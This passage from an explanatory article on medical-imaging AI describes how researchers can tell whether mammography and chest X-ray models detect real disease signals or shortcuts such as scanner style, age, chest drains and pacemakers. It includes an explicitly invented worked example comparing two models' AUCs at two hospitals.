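Images that naturally lack a lesion require neither editing nor retraining. Examples include images of the opposite breast, mammograms from before a tumour was visible, and colonoscopy frames with the polyp out of view. These images take more effort to collect, and they can differ from the lesion images in other ways. Two frames from one video may show different parts of the bowel, and a mammogram from three years ago may come from an older machine.

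Training on such images can also help. Gurram and colleagues added unedited colonoscopy frames and chest X-rays to the training of a later version of MedScope-4B. On 116 pairs of frames from a hospital that had supplied no training data, the later version had a sensitivity score of 0.61, compared with 0.42 for the earlier one.

### Telling a disease signal from a shortcut

If a model still works after the lesion is removed from the image, the remaining signal may be disease-related tissue or a shortcut. One check is to compare patients with healthy people who match them in every other way that might show in the image. For mammograms, these include scanner, hospital, age and breast density.

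Sourget and colleagues built a simple model that predicted fluid around the lungs using only a patient's birth year, sex and type of X-ray view. Its AUC was 0.72. A network that could infer those three facts from an X-ray might do as well without using any sign of the disease.

Matching can make groups very similar. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* paired each woman who developed cancer in her other breast with a similar woman who did not, and found no significant difference in age or density between the groups. But researchers can match only on what the hospital has recorded. Matching on density also removes a real risk factor, so the AUC afterwards measures what the model adds to density, not its overall ability to predict risk. It helps to report the AUC with and without density matching.

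Testing a model on X-rays from a new hospital can expose shortcuts that nobody recorded. When Sourget and colleagues tested their networks on full images from an American collection, those trained with the lungs hidden by a rectangle had an AUC of only 0.58 for fluid and 0.52 for pneumonia, compared with 0.72 and 0.62 for those trained on full images. The comparison is not quite fair, because the networks trained with the lungs hidden had never seen full images in training.

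Researchers can also check whether the signal predicts disease before anyone has diagnosed it. A mammogram taken before anyone suspected cancer can't show a clip from that cancer's biopsy. *An end to end deep learning model can detect the gist* reports an AUC of 0.73 for a network that predicted cancer from earlier mammograms radiologists had read as negative.

Even models built to find existing tumours carry some of this information. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes a comparison in which three such models predicted cancer over five years with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.65, against 0.67 for Mirai. Some of those cancers may already have been present and overlooked, so accurate predictions of cancers diagnosed several years later are better evidence that an image can show risk when there is no tumour.

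This check would miss some shortcuts. If a clinic for women with a family history of breast cancer uses its own type of scanner, the style of that scanner's images will predict later cancer. The researchers should therefore test the prediction separately for each scanner and clinic.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two models, A and B, learned to detect breast cancer from one hospital's scans. Researchers test both at that hospital and then at a new one with different scanners.

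| Images | AUC of model A | AUC of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole images, first hospital | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Lesion covered, first hospital | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Lesion covered, new hospital | 0.66 | 0.51 |

The AUC of 0.90 shows that both models separate cancer patients from healthy women well at the first hospital, but not what evidence they use. The fall to 0.68 when the lesion is covered suggests that both rely heavily on the lesion, as long as covering an equal area of normal tissue lowers the AUC much less.

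An AUC of 0.68 is still well above chance, so the models can get information from the rest of the image. That information could come from a signal spread through the breast, an uncovered part of the lesion, or a shortcut. The AUC doesn't show how much each model relies on it when the lesion is visible, because the lesion may provide the same information.

At the new hospital, model B does little better than guessing when the lesion is covered. This suggests that the extra information it used was a shortcut specific to the first hospital. But B may have learned a real texture that looks different on the new scanners. It may still detect visible tumours well, which the researchers can check by testing it on whole images from the new hospital.

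Model A's score of 0.66 counts against any explanation that applies only to the first hospital. Whatever A uses is present at both hospitals. With 100 women with cancer and 100 without, the margin of error is about 0.08 either way, so only model A is reliably above chance.

The result for A still doesn't prove that it detects disease, because some shortcuts exist in every hospital. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a model can learn to recognize the drain instead of the collapsed lung. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) notes that researchers have found this shortcut in two separate collections of X-rays. In mammography, many hospitals tape a small metal marker to the skin over a lump the woman has felt. Covering the lump in the image might leave the marker visible.

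Age could also explain A's AUC of 0.66, because women with breast cancer are older on average. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists age among the traits that can act as unintended clues in medical images. If matching the women on age lowered the AUC to 0.52, the model was probably estimating their age. If the AUC stayed near 0.66 after matching on age, density and scanner, and A also predicted cancers diagnosed years later, the most likely explanation would be a spread-out disease signal.

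### Where the overlap test is still useful

A device that claims to show where a lesion is has to get the location right. Both systems in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* make this claim. Lunit's product adds heat-map marks, and a Norwegian research model highlights a square in each view and colours it by risk. Comparing these marks with biopsy-confirmed tumours tests the device's answer, regardless of the evidence that produced it. The test should also count marks on healthy tissue, because otherwise a device could pass by marking the whole breast.

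For other models, a mismatch can show researchers where to look more closely. In some X-rays, Sourget and colleagues' heat maps for enlarged hearts highlighted pacemakers. People with an enlarged heart are more likely to have a pacemaker, but the device isn't a sign of the enlargement. Researchers can test whether the model relies on the pacemaker by erasing it and checking whether the score falls. They should run the same tests on a sample of images where the heat map matches the expert's region, since they could otherwise miss a model's reliance on a chest drain inside that region.
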